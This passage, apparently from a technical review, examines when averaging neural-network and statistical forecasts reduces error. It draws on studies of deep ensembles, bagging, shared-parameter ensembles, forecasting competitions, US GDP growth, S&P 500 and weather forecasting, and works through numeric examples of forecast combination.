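For example, if two networks forecast growth of 2.2% and 2.6%, each with a variance of 0.25, the combined forecast has a mean of 2.4% and a variance of 0.29, of which 0.04 comes from the difference between the two forecasts.

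Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, compared simple deep ensembles, which weight all networks equally, with Bayesian ones, which sample and weight networks by their probability given the data. The Bayesian ensembles were no more accurate on four classification tasks. One likely reason is that these probabilities are not designed to make errors cancel. Under standard assumptions, they concentrate around a single best network as the amount of data grows, so the ensemble's members make nearly the same errors.

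### How different separately started networks are

Fort and colleagues compared networks by their parameters and their predictions, because networks with different parameters can still make identical predictions. They trained networks of three designs, with accuracies ranging from 64% to 90%, on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories.

The parameters of separately started networks were almost unrelated. Their predictions also differed, by about the same amount for every pair. By contrast, versions of a network saved at different points in one run gave most test images the same labels.

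The researchers then looked for alternatives close to a single trained network. They moved its parameters in random directions, switched off random units, and drew new parameters from normal distributions fitted to the last stretch of training. They plotted each new network's accuracy against how often its labels differed from the original's, because making a network worse is an easy way to make it different. At a given accuracy, networks trained from separate starting points differed from the original much more than the nearby ones did. The gap was wider on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

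Fort and colleagues also gave the networks photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in their training data. They measured disagreement among the members on a scale where zero means that all agree. Separately started networks scored 0.384, versions from a single run 0.153, networks produced by random moves around one solution 0.155, and networks drawn from one of the normal distributions 0.034.

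These results fit a picture of the training loss as a landscape, where each point is a setting of the parameters and its height is the loss. Earlier work had found that the loss becomes high along a straight line between two trained networks, which supports Perrone and Cooper's warning against averaging the parameters of separate runs. It had also found curved paths between the networks along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that accuracy hardly changed along it, while the predictions changed a great deal.

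The experiments used image labels, so they do not show how far two networks' forecasts of economic growth will differ. Even the separately started networks disagreed less than networks with unrelated predictions would have.

### Why resampling the data can hurt

Averaging networks trained on independent data sets would also reduce the data variance. In *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) used a simplified model of a network to compare adding seeds with adding data sets under a fixed computing budget. Adding seeds was typically more efficient for narrow networks, and adding data sets for wide ones. This agrees with Neal and colleagues' finding that wide networks have little seed variance.

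An economist who has only one history can use bagging to imitate having several independent ones. For each network, bagging draws observations from that history at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some observations then appear several times and others not at all. In a sample of N, a given observation has a 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N chance of appearing at least once, which is about 63% for large N. With 120 quarters of data, each network would be trained on about 76 different quarters.

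Bagging works well for regression trees partly because it makes the trees differ. An algorithm without random choices builds the same tree every time from the same data. Neural networks trained with different seeds already differ, so bagging adds less useful variety, and it still leaves more than a third of the distinct observations out of each network's training data. In the worked example, suppose bagging raised the run-to-run variance from 3 to 4 and added 0.5 to the rest of the error. The average of five networks would then have an MSE of 8.3 instead of 7.6.

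Training every member of an ensemble on all the data is a better default than bagging. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and Hauptvogel and Igel found the same in 2024. Thirty years earlier, Krogh and Vedelsby had mixed results in experiments with withheld examples. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), which includes tests on time series, says that bagging can harm deep ensembles because each member trains on fewer distinct examples. Bagging might still help if a network is unusually sensitive to a few observations.

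### Cheaper substitutes

A five-member ensemble takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network. The extra computation hardly matters for a small network that trains in a minute, but it matters for large ones, and researchers have proposed several ways to reduce it.

Dropout at prediction time needs only one training run. The forecaster leaves dropout switched on, runs the trained network many times with different units missing, and averages the outputs. Snapshot ensembles also need one run, during which the forecaster saves the parameters at several points. Some methods repeatedly raise and lower the size of the training steps so that the network leaves one solution and settles in another. When Fort and colleagues tested a method of this kind, the resulting networks differed less from one another than separately started networks did.

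Snapshots also vary in quality, so poor ones can make an equally weighted average worse. Hauptvogel and Igel chose weights that reduced how often pairs of members were wrong together on held-out data. This improved accuracy and made it safe to include several snapshots from each run. However, the method needs extra held-out data, which a forecaster with a short history may not be able to set aside.

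Another approach trains several members at once and has them share most of their parameters. In BatchEnsemble, the best-known version, all members use the same table of parameters, but each member multiplies every row and column by a number of its own. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so four separate networks need four million for that layer, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000.

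*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on photographs in ten categories and on heavily corrupted versions of them. Log loss in the table measures how little probability a method gave to the correct category, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Disagreement among members | Accuracy, corrupted images | Log loss, corrupted images |
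|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | – | 55.8% | 2.55 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.022 | 57.8% | 2.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.037 | 57.5% | 1.68 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 54.7% | 2.36 |

Dropout achieved part of the deep ensemble's improvement in log loss, but BatchEnsemble achieved almost none. Its members made nearly the same predictions, and in a smaller test on handwritten digits their parameters were also nearly identical. Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller networks and shorter training than BatchEnsemble's inventors, who had reported better results, so the method may work better at a larger scale.

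Ensemble members that share parameters can still differ. *LoMETab* (2026) lets members differ in richer ways and start further apart. On tabular data, its predictions broadly improved as the members became more diverse. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, used a shared-parameter ensemble called TabM to predict how often motorists would make insurance claims. TabM gained more from additional data than standard networks did, and each doubling of the data removed about a quarter of the gap between its loss and the estimated minimum. Predicting claims is closer to economic forecasting than tasks with photographs are, but the study does not show how much of TabM's advantage came from averaging.

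The reported advantage of these methods also depends on what they are compared with. *Virtual neural networks* (2026) reports that its shared-parameter design beat deep ensembles with the same total number of trainable parameters. Matching the totals makes each member of the deep ensemble much smaller than the shared network, so the result may not apply to an economist who can train five full-sized networks.

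Finally, a forecaster can average the parameters from the last part of a single run, which produces one network that takes no more computation to use than one of the original networks. Unlike the parameters from separate runs, those from late in one run usually lie in the same region of low loss, so their average also has low loss. Fort and colleagues found that this averaging improved the individual networks, and that averaging the forecasts of separately started networks then brought a further gain.

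### Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model

Many networks now start from the parameters of an existing model instead of random ones. A laboratory first trains a large model on a broad collection of data (pretraining), and other people then train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). If an economist fine-tunes one pretrained model five times, all five copies share the effects of the random choices made during pretraining.

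Suppose that, in the worked example, pretraining accounts for 2 of the 3 units of seed variance and fine-tuning for the other 1. Averaging five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network then reduces the MSE from 10 to 9.2, because it divides only the fine-tuning variance by five. Averaging five separately pretrained networks would reduce it to 7.6.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured this effect in small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued with different data orders. The longer the models had shared their training, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a simple curve. The researchers expect the same limitation in ensembles made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and trains small additions to them.

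Fine-tuned copies of one model can still differ enough to be worth averaging. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta, and continued its training on mathematical text in eight separate runs. The average score on three mathematics tests was 35.8% for one model, 38.8% for two averaged, 40.4% for four and 40.6% for eight.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a large pretrained model has many variants close to it in parameter space that are good at different tasks. Its method tries many random changes to the parameters, selects the best variants and combines their answers. Fort and colleagues had found little useful variety around a single solution, but their networks were small and had no pretraining. *Neural Thickets* reports that its method needs a large enough model with enough pretraining, which may explain the difference.

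### One larger network instead

An economist could use the computing needed for five networks to train one larger network instead. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an average of four image-recognition networks with a single wider network that was about equally accurate. Both did better than one small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81, and it was 0.76 on a newly collected set of test images.

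Across a large collection of networks, Abe and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary test images closely predicted accuracy on shifted images, which differed from the training data. Ensembles, which have a reputation for coping well with such differences, followed the same pattern as single networks, even when they mixed different designs. They did better on shifted images only to the extent that they did better on ordinary ones.

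Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved that, for a simplified kind of network, the average of infinitely many networks makes the same prediction, for every input, as one infinitely wide network. The internal units of these networks are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how the output combines them. The networks being averaged are overparameterised, meaning that each has more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit every example exactly. Among all the exact fits, training picks the one with the smallest parameters.

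An ensemble of finite networks also performs about as well as one wider network, because both methods reduce variance by a similar amount and have the same expected forecast. Averaging M networks divides the seed variance by M, and making one network M times as wide divides it by about M. In the worked example, a network five times as wide would also have an MSE of about 7.6, and neither method can reduce the MSE below 7. In an experiment on Californian house prices with 12,000 training examples, ensembles of ordinary neural networks did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

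Real networks often don't meet the proof's conditions. The proof assumes fixed random internal units, but ordinary networks adjust theirs during training, and Dern and colleagues acknowledge that fixed random units cannot fully explain how these networks behave. The exact equivalence also requires training without a penalty on large parameters. With a penalty, the difference between the ensemble and the wide network can grow in proportion to the penalty.

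Kim and colleagues trained language models on only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and assumed unlimited computing. Under the usual training recipe, larger models eventually did worse because they fitted the limited text too closely. Raising the penalty to up to thirty times its usual value solved this problem, and the loss then fell steadily with model size towards an estimated limit of 3.43. The estimated limit was lower, at 3.34, for averages of models with 300 million parameters each.

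These limits are extrapolations, but an average of three such models already had a loss below 3.43. When the members were half that size, the limit for their average was worse than the limit for a single model. The ensemble's limit improved further, to 3.27, when each member trained for longer with a weaker penalty. These settings made the members fit their training text more closely than is best for a model used alone, so a fair comparison should tune the members for use in an average. Economic forecasters also have fixed data and can buy more computing, but their data sets are far smaller and their networks are used for a different task.

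Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found another reason the two methods can differ, which is that disagreement between runs of language models falls much more slowly with size than Dern and colleagues' simplified networks would suggest. In one family of models trained from separate seeds, their fitted curves imply that a model five times as large has about 23% less disagreement and about 32% less of the avoidable error that averaging cannot remove. Averaging five models removes 80% of the disagreement and none of the other error. By these figures, averaging lowers error more for the same number of parameters if disagreement makes up more than about 36% of the avoidable error. That share rises with model size, so averaging compares better with training a single larger model as models grow.

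Researchers still disagree about how much ensembles help on shifted data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network on shifted data, although the two did equally well on ordinary data. A 2025 study reached the same conclusion after matching the number of training steps. But the review also cites a 2026 study which found that improving the training of individual members helped more than adding members.

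Abe and colleagues still recommended ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because it is not always easy to find a single larger network that does as well. Some of the extra computation needed to run an ensemble can also be avoided. Kim and colleagues generated text from an average of eight models and trained one new model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over a single model. For a small forecasting network, an economist can train both five copies and one wider version, and compare them out of sample.

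## Tests of neural-network averages in forecasting

A test can measure what averaging adds only if it compares the average with the individual models in it. Forecasting competitions mostly compare whole entries, so an ensemble may win because of averaging or simply because its models are good. A few recent studies also report the individual models' errors.

### Forecasting competitions

Spyros Makridakis has run a series of forecasting contests, the M competitions, since 1982, in which entrants forecast values that the organisers hold back. Wang and colleagues report that in the first contest, which used 1,001 series, a simple average was more accurate than the individual methods. Makridakis and Robert Winkler found in 1983 that including more methods made the average more accurate and less dependent on which methods were included.

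The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 series from business, finance and economics. An equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall. Neural networks did badly by themselves. The six entries that used only machine learning ranked between 23rd and 57th out of 60 (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019, *N-BEATS*).

The winner of M4, Slawek Smyl, combined a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time and carries an internal state forward, with a classical method that projects a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern. The team in second place trained decision trees to choose weights for several statistical models. Its entry finished ahead of those that used equal weights, although the entries also combined different models. The team could learn its weights from 100,000 series, while an economist forecasting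 one country's growth has a single short record.

A year later Oreshkin and colleagues tested an ensemble of 180 neural networks on the M4 data. They varied the members in three ways:

- They trained networks to minimise three different error measures.
- They gave them six different lengths of history, from two to seven times as long as the period to forecast.
- They started them from different random parameters. The total of 180 implies ten starts for each combination of error measure and history.

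The combined forecast was the median of the members' forecasts. M4 scores entries relative to a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value and scores 1.0. Smyl's winning entry scored 0.821 and the runner-up 0.838, while the new ensemble scored 0.795. This result is weaker evidence than winning the competition would have been, because the outcomes were already public. It is also weak evidence about the effect of averaging, because all the top M4 entries were ensembles too.

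The paper contains one direct test of combining forecasts. Oreshkin and colleagues built one ensemble from a generic network design and another from a design that must split each forecast into a trend and a seasonal pattern. They then took the median forecast of all the networks in both ensembles. The table gives the errors on M4 and two older collections of time series.

| Data and error measure | Generic design | Trend-and-season design | Both together |
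|---|---|---|---|
| M4, score relative to the naive forecast | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
| M3, percentage error | 12.47 | 12.43 | 12.37 |
| Tourism, percentage error | 18.47 | 18.97 | 18.52 |

The merged ensemble had a lower error than the average of the two separate ensembles' errors on all three collections. Compared with the better of the two ensembles, its error was lower by 0.5% or less on M4 and M3 and slightly higher on the tourism data. Small gains would be expected because each ensemble had already averaged out most of the variation between random starts, and merging them could only remove errors specific to one design.

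Oreshkin and colleagues also found that dropout and penalties on large parameters improved individual networks but made the ensemble worse. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that a weaker penalty works better for models that will be averaged.

In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast unit sales at Walmart stores. The winner averaged several decision-tree models with equal weights, and the third-place entry did the same with 43 neural networks. These rankings show that equal-weight averages can compete with the best methods available, but they do not show how much averaging improved on the individual models.

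The choice between mean and median may matter more for networks than for professional forecasters because training runs sometimes fail. In 2014, Nikolaos Kourentzes and colleagues compared the mean, median and mode of neural-network ensembles. Forecasts rarely coincide exactly, so the researchers took the mode to be the peak of a smooth curve showing where the forecasts cluster. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, extreme forecasts affected the mean most and the mode least. The mode was also the most accurate, followed by the median.

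### Pretrained forecasting models

Several laboratories now publish forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series. A user can apply one to a new series without training anything, so running several and combining their forecasts takes little work.

*TimeCopilot* (2025) describes software for averaging forecasts from several models. Its ensemble of pretrained models had the best overall results among publicly reproducible entries on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 24 data sets and more than 144,000 series. The computation for the whole benchmark cost about $24. Because the comparison included individual pretrained models, the result is evidence that an ensemble can beat the best single model, at least over a large and varied set of series, where the best model overall will not be the best on every series.

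*Toto 2.0* (2026) goes back to learned weights. Its ensemble combines ten pretrained models, with new weights for each stretch of data, following the method that came second in M4. Five of the models are different sizes of Toto, and the other five come from other developers. Equal weights would give the Toto models half of the total weight even though they probably share many errors, which is a good reason to let the weights vary here. Neither work separates the effect of combining models from the effect of their quality.

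### Random networks and US growth

The most detailed macroeconomic test is by Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*. They forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for 48 quarters, using 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series.

Ballarin and colleagues used echo state networks, a type of recurrent network whose internal parameters are drawn at random and never changed. Training fits only the last layer, by a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The networks are therefore quick to fit, and each ensemble has 1,000 of them. But the random draw matters a great deal, because no later training can correct a poor one. Ballarin and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between networks with the same settings and data.

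They compared equal weights and the median with several adaptive schemes, which revise the weights every quarter according to each network's past errors. The simplest, Follow-the-Leader, puts all the weight on the network with the smallest accumulated error so far and shares it equally if there is a tie. A more gradual scheme, Hedge, gives every network some weight, in proportion to

exp(−η × accumulated error)

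The learning rate η controls how strongly the weights respond to past errors. Suppose three networks have accumulated squared errors of 10, 11 and 14. Follow-the-Leader uses only the first network. With η = 1, Hedge gives the three networks weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. With η = 0.1, the weights are 39%, 35% and 26%, close to a simple average. A variant, AdaHedge, sets η from the networks' past errors and lowers it when networks with substantial weight have very different errors.

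The table gives each MSE as a fraction of the MSE from always forecasting the average growth of the estimation period. The benchmark is an autoregression, which forecasts growth from the previous quarter's growth alone. Ballarin and other colleagues published the single networks in 2024. A "reservoir" is a block of randomly connected units, and the designs with two reservoirs process monthly and daily data separately.

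| Ensemble | Single model | Simple average | Median | Follow-the-Leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive benchmark | 0.758 | – | – | – | – |
| **Same settings, different random draws** | | | | | |
| One reservoir, 30 units | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.939 | 0.664 | 0.711 |
| One reservoir, 120 units | 0.826 | 0.877 | 0.885 | 0.619 | 0.667 |
| Two reservoirs, settings A | 0.901 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.660 | 0.669 |
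| Two reservoirs, settings B | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
| **Varied memory and penalty as well** | | | | | |
| One reservoir, 30 units | 0.967 | 0.806 | 0.893 | 0.605 | 0.568 |
| One reservoir, 120 units | 0.826 | 0.754 | 0.804 | 0.579 | 0.528 |
| Two reservoirs, settings A | 0.901 | 0.747 | 0.814 | 0.686 | 0.579 |
| Two reservoirs, settings B | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.967 | 0.465 | 0.484 |

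The simple average did poorly. Among the ensembles with the same settings, it beat the published single network in two of the four designs and the autoregression only in the last design. Ballarin and colleagues tested 16 ensembles, including some that varied only the memory or only the penalty. The simple average beat the autoregression in four of them, while AdaHedge did so in all 16. Averaging 1,000 networks removes nearly all the variation due to the random draws, so most of the remaining error must be noise in growth itself or error that the networks share.

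The simple average was more accurate than the median in all 16 ensembles, the opposite of the ranking in Kourentzes and colleagues' tests. In the ensembles with varied penalties, heavy penalties pushed many networks towards a nearly constant forecast. The median was probably close to their forecasts, while the simple average kept part of the signal from the other networks. In the last row of the table, the median was hardly better than forecasting average growth every quarter.

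Follow-the-Leader beat the simple average in 14 of the 16 ensembles. However, it usually relies on one network at a time, so its success is evidence for choosing a member rather than for averaging. In the ensembles with the same settings, it was at least as accurate as the best individual networks. A fixed choice of network could have matched this only by luck, but Follow-the-Leader can switch networks as the record grows. In the ensembles with varied memory and penalty, some individual networks beat Follow-the-Leader, with errors up to 60% below those from always forecasting average growth.

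These results go against the usual finding that it is hard to beat equal weights with estimated ones. One reason may be that the networks differed so much and so persistently in quality that even a short record could identify some of the good ones. This was clearer with a wider range of settings. In the design with two reservoirs and settings B, the simple average worsened from 0.730 to 0.832 because it weighted the many poor networks as heavily as the good ones. Follow-the-Leader gave the poor networks no weight and improved from 0.587 to 0.465, 39% below the autoregression. Ballarin and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation, because the adaptive schemes had a much larger advantage when the pool contained the ideal forecasting model.

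The comparison covers only 48 quarters, though, and with squared errors a few unusual quarters can decide a ranking, especially among so many ensembles and weighting schemes. Ballarin and colleagues repeated the comparison with new random draws, fewer predictors and a limit on the largest losses, and Follow-the-Leader and AdaHedge remained the best schemes. But these checks cannot show how the schemes would do in other periods. Follow-the-Leader also did worse than the simple average in two of the ensembles that varied only the penalty, by 0.896 to 0.826 and by 0.907 to 0.741. AdaHedge, which spreads its weights more, never did worse than the simple average and looks like the safer choice.

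The theory in the paper gives little reassurance about samples this small. It limits a scheme's expected regret, which is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the network that turns out best. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and are independent over time, the simplest limit for Follow-the-Leader is

2 + (2 log K + 4)/Δ²

where K is the number of networks and Δ is the gap in expected loss between the best network and the second best. No scheme can have a regret above 48 over 48 quarters. With 1,000 networks, the formula gives a limit below 48 only if Δ is larger than about 0.62, and the two best of 1,000 similar networks will be much closer than that. Ballarin and colleagues describe their limits as conservative, and the evidence for the adaptive schemes rests on the measured errors.

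In *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2022), Philippe Goulet Coulombe forecasts inflation by averaging many copies of a neural network. The network has separate parts for influences such as expected inflation and spare capacity in the economy. He trains each copy on a different random part of the history, so the quarters left out can be used to test it, which helps when data are scarce. The method combines averaging with a new network design, so comparing it with standard inflation models tests both together.

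### Ten seeds and the S&P 500

Averaging over seeds is common in finance and insurance. In their 2020 study of US stock returns, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu trained each network from several random seeds and averaged the forecasts. They did this to make the networks more stable before comparing them with other models, so their comparison does not measure the effect of averaging. Richman averaged predictions of insurance claims over five seeds and counted all five runs in the total computation.

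Sitaula and Opitz (2026) measured the effect of averaging in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*. They used data from 2006 to 2025 to forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices. They tested a plain three-layer recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with internal gates that control what information it keeps. They trained ten networks of each type with different seeds and averaged each type's forecasts with equal weights.

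The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE, over 966 trading days. The naive forecast is that tomorrow's close will equal today's.

| | Plain recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSE of the ten networks | 53.97 | 54.06 |
| RMSE of their average | 53.71 | 53.90 |
| Reduction | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| RMSE of the naive forecast | 53.16 | 53.16 |

Averaging improved on the typical network. The best of the ten plain networks, with an RMSE of 53.24, beat the averaged forecast, and the naive forecast beat that network. The differences between the two averaged forecasts and the naive forecast were not statistically significant.

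The Krogh-Vedelsby identity helps explain why averaging reduced the error so little. For the plain networks, squaring the RMSEs gives an MSE of about 2,913 for the typical member and 2,885 for the average forecast. The difference, 28, is about 1% of the members' MSE. By the identity, it is also the mean squared distance of the ten forecasts from their average, so a typical network was about 5 index points from the average, while its error was about 54 points. The correlation formula gives a correlation of about 0.99 between the errors of any two networks.

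Most of the error the networks shared came from news. The index moves when investors learn something new, which no network can forecast from past prices. The naive forecast, which involves no training, had an MSE of about 2,826. If this is close to the lowest achievable, the plain networks added only about 87 to the MSE, and averaging removed about a third of that. Most of the rest was the same for every seed, so even averaging over an unlimited number of seeds would have lowered the RMSE only to about 53.68, still worse than the naive forecast.

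Sitaula and Opitz offer two explanations: the networks had converged on similar solutions, and an almost unpredictable series leaves little room for improvement. The figures fit both. Averaging made a noticeable difference to the error that the networks themselves caused, but that error was a tiny share of the total.

The study also shows that the best member can easily mislead. The best of 180 plain one-layer networks had an RMSE of 52.99, slightly below that of the naive forecast, but none of the six designs beat the naive forecast on average. With that many attempts, one good result is likely to be luck. Researchers who report only their best run can make a useless method look successful. Sitaula and Opitz found that this practice, together with scoring forecasts against smoothed prices and leaving out the naive forecast, can create an apparent improvement of 30 to 40%.

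### Chaotic systems and weather

Averaging can remove much more of the error when the outcome contains no noise. Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing*, tested it on the Hénon map, a simple formula that produces a chaotic series:

x(t+1) = 1 − 1.4x(t)² + 0.3x(t−1)

Anyone who knows the formula and the exact last two values can compute the next value exactly. A network has to learn the formula from data, and chaos makes its small mistakes grow roughly exponentially from step to step. The researchers used the same type of random network as Ballarin and colleagues and fed each forecast back into the network to forecast further ahead.

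The individual networks' errors differed by a factor of almost 100. The simple average of 100 networks was more accurate than most of its members and almost as accurate as the best, and it did not require identifying the best network beforehand. An average that gave more weight to networks with smaller past errors was slightly more accurate than the simple average.

The state of the Hénon map is a point in a plane. After one step, the networks' forecasts scattered around the true point in every direction. As the forecasts went further ahead, the map stretched the errors along one direction and shrank them in the other. After about ten steps, the forecasts were spread up to 65 times as widely along the stretched direction as across it. They lay on both sides of the true point along this direction, so averaging cancelled much of the error.

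Averaging only modestly extended how far ahead the networks could forecast. Individual networks gave usable forecasts for 20 to 25 steps, and their average did so for about 25. Errors in the Hénon map grow by about 50% at each step, so even an average with half the error of a single network stays accurate for less than two extra steps.

Estevez Moya and colleagues built 250 ensembles of each size from 10 to 320 networks. Larger ensembles were more accurate throughout the range, but each doubling cut the RMSE by less than the roughly 29% expected if the networks' errors were independent and centred on the truth. The researchers suspect that very bad networks are the cause, because a few random draws produce enormous errors and a larger ensemble is more likely to include one. Another possible cause is shared error, since all the networks learned from the same data. Repeating the experiment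 with medians could distinguish the two causes, because medians would help only against the very bad networks.

The experiment also showed that averaging forecasts can produce a state the system would never reach. The true states of the Hénon map lie on a curved shape, and after 28 steps the individual forecasts had spread so far along the curve that their average lay off it. Weather forecasters face the same problem. If one model predicts a storm over Ireland and another predicts one over France, their average shows two weak storms, which neither model predicted.

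Google DeepMind's weather model FGN uses several networks without blending their forecasts in this way. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks separately from different random starting parameters. Each network produces 14 global weather forecasts for the next 15 days in six-hour steps, making 56 forecasts in all. A single network computes every step of a given forecast, so each forecast remains a consistent sequence of weather maps.

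The 14 forecasts from one network differ because the program feeds the network a new set of 32 random numbers at each step. The random numbers represent the unpredictable part of the weather, while the differences between the four networks represent uncertainty about the model itself, as in a deep ensemble. Users can estimate the probability of an event, such as a cyclone passing over a given place, from the share of the 56 forecasts that show it. They can also take the average as a single best forecast.

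Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, on weather from 2023. FGN's average forecast had an RMSE 5.8% lower than GenCast's. FGN also did 6.5% better on the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole set of forecasts and equals the absolute error when there is only one forecast.

The four networks account for only part of this improvement. A version of FGN with one network of GenCast's size beat GenCast by 2.7% on the second score, and training that network on longer sequences of its own forecasts raised the advantage to 4%. The step from 4% to 6.5% came from using four networks instead of one, making each about three times as large, and forecasting in steps of 6 hours instead of 12. Alet and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so averaging over seeds may have contributed most of the last 2.5 points or very little. Each of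 the four networks took about 490 chip-days to train, so a test of one network against four of the same size would help people decide whether to train the extra ones.

Alet and colleagues also had to replace one of the four networks because it produced several unstable forecasts during validation. They noticed the problem in the fine detail of its weather maps, retrained the network with a different seed, and checked that the new one behaved normally. Each network supplies a quarter of the forecasts, so checking each one separately matters more than it would in an ensemble of hundreds.

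## Why different models make different errors

Repeated runs of one network share the same data and design, so averaging them doesn't remove the errors these cause. Separately built models can also differ in what information they use, how they simplify the economy, and how quickly their forecasts adjust when it changes. Any of these differences can make the models' errors less correlated and so reduce the error of the average forecast.

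### Different information

Suppose growth is normally 2%. Exports either add or subtract 0.6 points, consumer spending either adds or subtracts 0.4 points, and all four combinations are equally likely. One forecaster knows what exports will do and assumes that spending will have no effect, so this forecaster is always wrong by 0.4 points and has an MSE of 0.16. A second forecaster knows only what spending will do and has an MSE of 0.36.

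If exports and spending both rise, growth is 3.0%. The two forecasts are 2.6% and 2.4%, so their average of 2.5% is 0.5 percentage points too low. If exports rise and spending falls, growth is 2.2%. The forecasts are then 2.6% and 1.6%, and their average of 2.1% is only 0.1 points too low. In the other two cases, the average is too high by the same amounts. Over all four cases, the average has a mean squared error of 0.13, which is lower than either forecaster's.

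The average is still too close to 2%. Each effect appears in only one of the two forecasts, so averaging halves it. Starting at 2% and adding each forecast's full difference from 2% would give the exact answer in every case. Real forecasters share most of their data, which reduces this problem but also reduces the benefit of combining their forecasts.

### Different simplifications

Models that use the same data can also err in different directions. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) reworked an example from Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, an index of the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries. One model assumed that output grows by the same amount every year, and the other that it grows by the same percentage. For 1960, the models forecast 108.1 and 112.1. The average, 110.1, was close to the actual figure of 110.0.

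Two years later both forecasts were too low, at 118.0 and 123.2 against an actual 125.0. From 1950 to 1965, the sum of squared errors was 263 for the constant-amount model and 84 for the constant-percentage model. For the simple average it was about 110, calculated from the yearly errors, so averaging did worse than the constant-percentage model alone. Giving the constant-amount model a weight of 16% reduced the sum to 79, but nobody could have known in 1950 that this was a good weight.

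### Different speeds of adjustment

A structural break is a lasting change in how the economy behaves. Suppose growth varies around a mean of 3% a year with a variance of 1, and then the mean falls permanently to 1%. A slow model forecasts 3% every year because it relies on a very long history, which a few new observations hardly change. A fast model forecasts that growth will be the same as last year. The table gives their expected MSEs.

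| Period | Slow model | Fast model | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years before the shift | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Year of the shift | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.25 |
| Next four years | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| All 15 years | 2.33 | 2.27 | 1.78 |

The slow model is more accurate than the average before the shift, and the fast model is more accurate than the average after it. Over all 15 years, the average is clearly the most accurate. If the shift had never happened, the slow model would have been best, so averaging loses some accuracy in stable times.

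In *Forecast Combinations*, Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010) apply this idea to professional forecasters and statistical models. A professional can respond to a new policy as soon as the government announces it, while a model with fixed parameters reacts only once the data change. In stable times, the model may make better use of past data. They tested combinations of the two on 14 US economic variables at four forecast horizons, or 56 cases in all. An equal-weight average of four statistical models and the mean survey forecast beat the survey forecast alone in only 18 cases. The survey was often the most accurate of the five forecasts but had only a fifth of the weight. An average of the survey and just two models beat the survey alone in 22 cases.

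### When pooling beats the best model

Hendry and Clements wanted to explain why combinations sometimes beat even the best individual forecast. If the economy is stable and a forecaster has the correct model, no other forecast from the same information, including a combination, has a lower MSE. Since combinations often help in practice, either the models must be wrong or the economy must be unstable.

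Hendry and Clements then assume that each model is wrong because it omits a variable that the other includes, like the two forecasters of exports and spending. The part of a model's MSE that comes from the omitted variable is its avoidable error. If the two variables are uncorrelated, the average beats the better model as long as the worse model's avoidable error is less than three times as large. In the example it is 2.25 times as large, so the average beats the better model. The average always beats the worse model, which Hendry and Clements describe as insurance.

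Now suppose the mean of one variable shifts, so that weak spending starts to lower growth by 0.5 points on average. The exports forecaster misses this, and its avoidable error rises from 0.16 to 0.41. The spending forecaster accounts for it, so its error stays at 0.36. The average now has an error of 0.19, about half that of the better forecaster, whereas before the shift its error was only 19% below the better forecaster's. But a larger shift can make the average less accurate than the better forecaster. If spending lowered growth by a full point, the exports forecaster's error would be 1.16 and the average's would be 0.38, slightly above the spending forecaster's 0.36.

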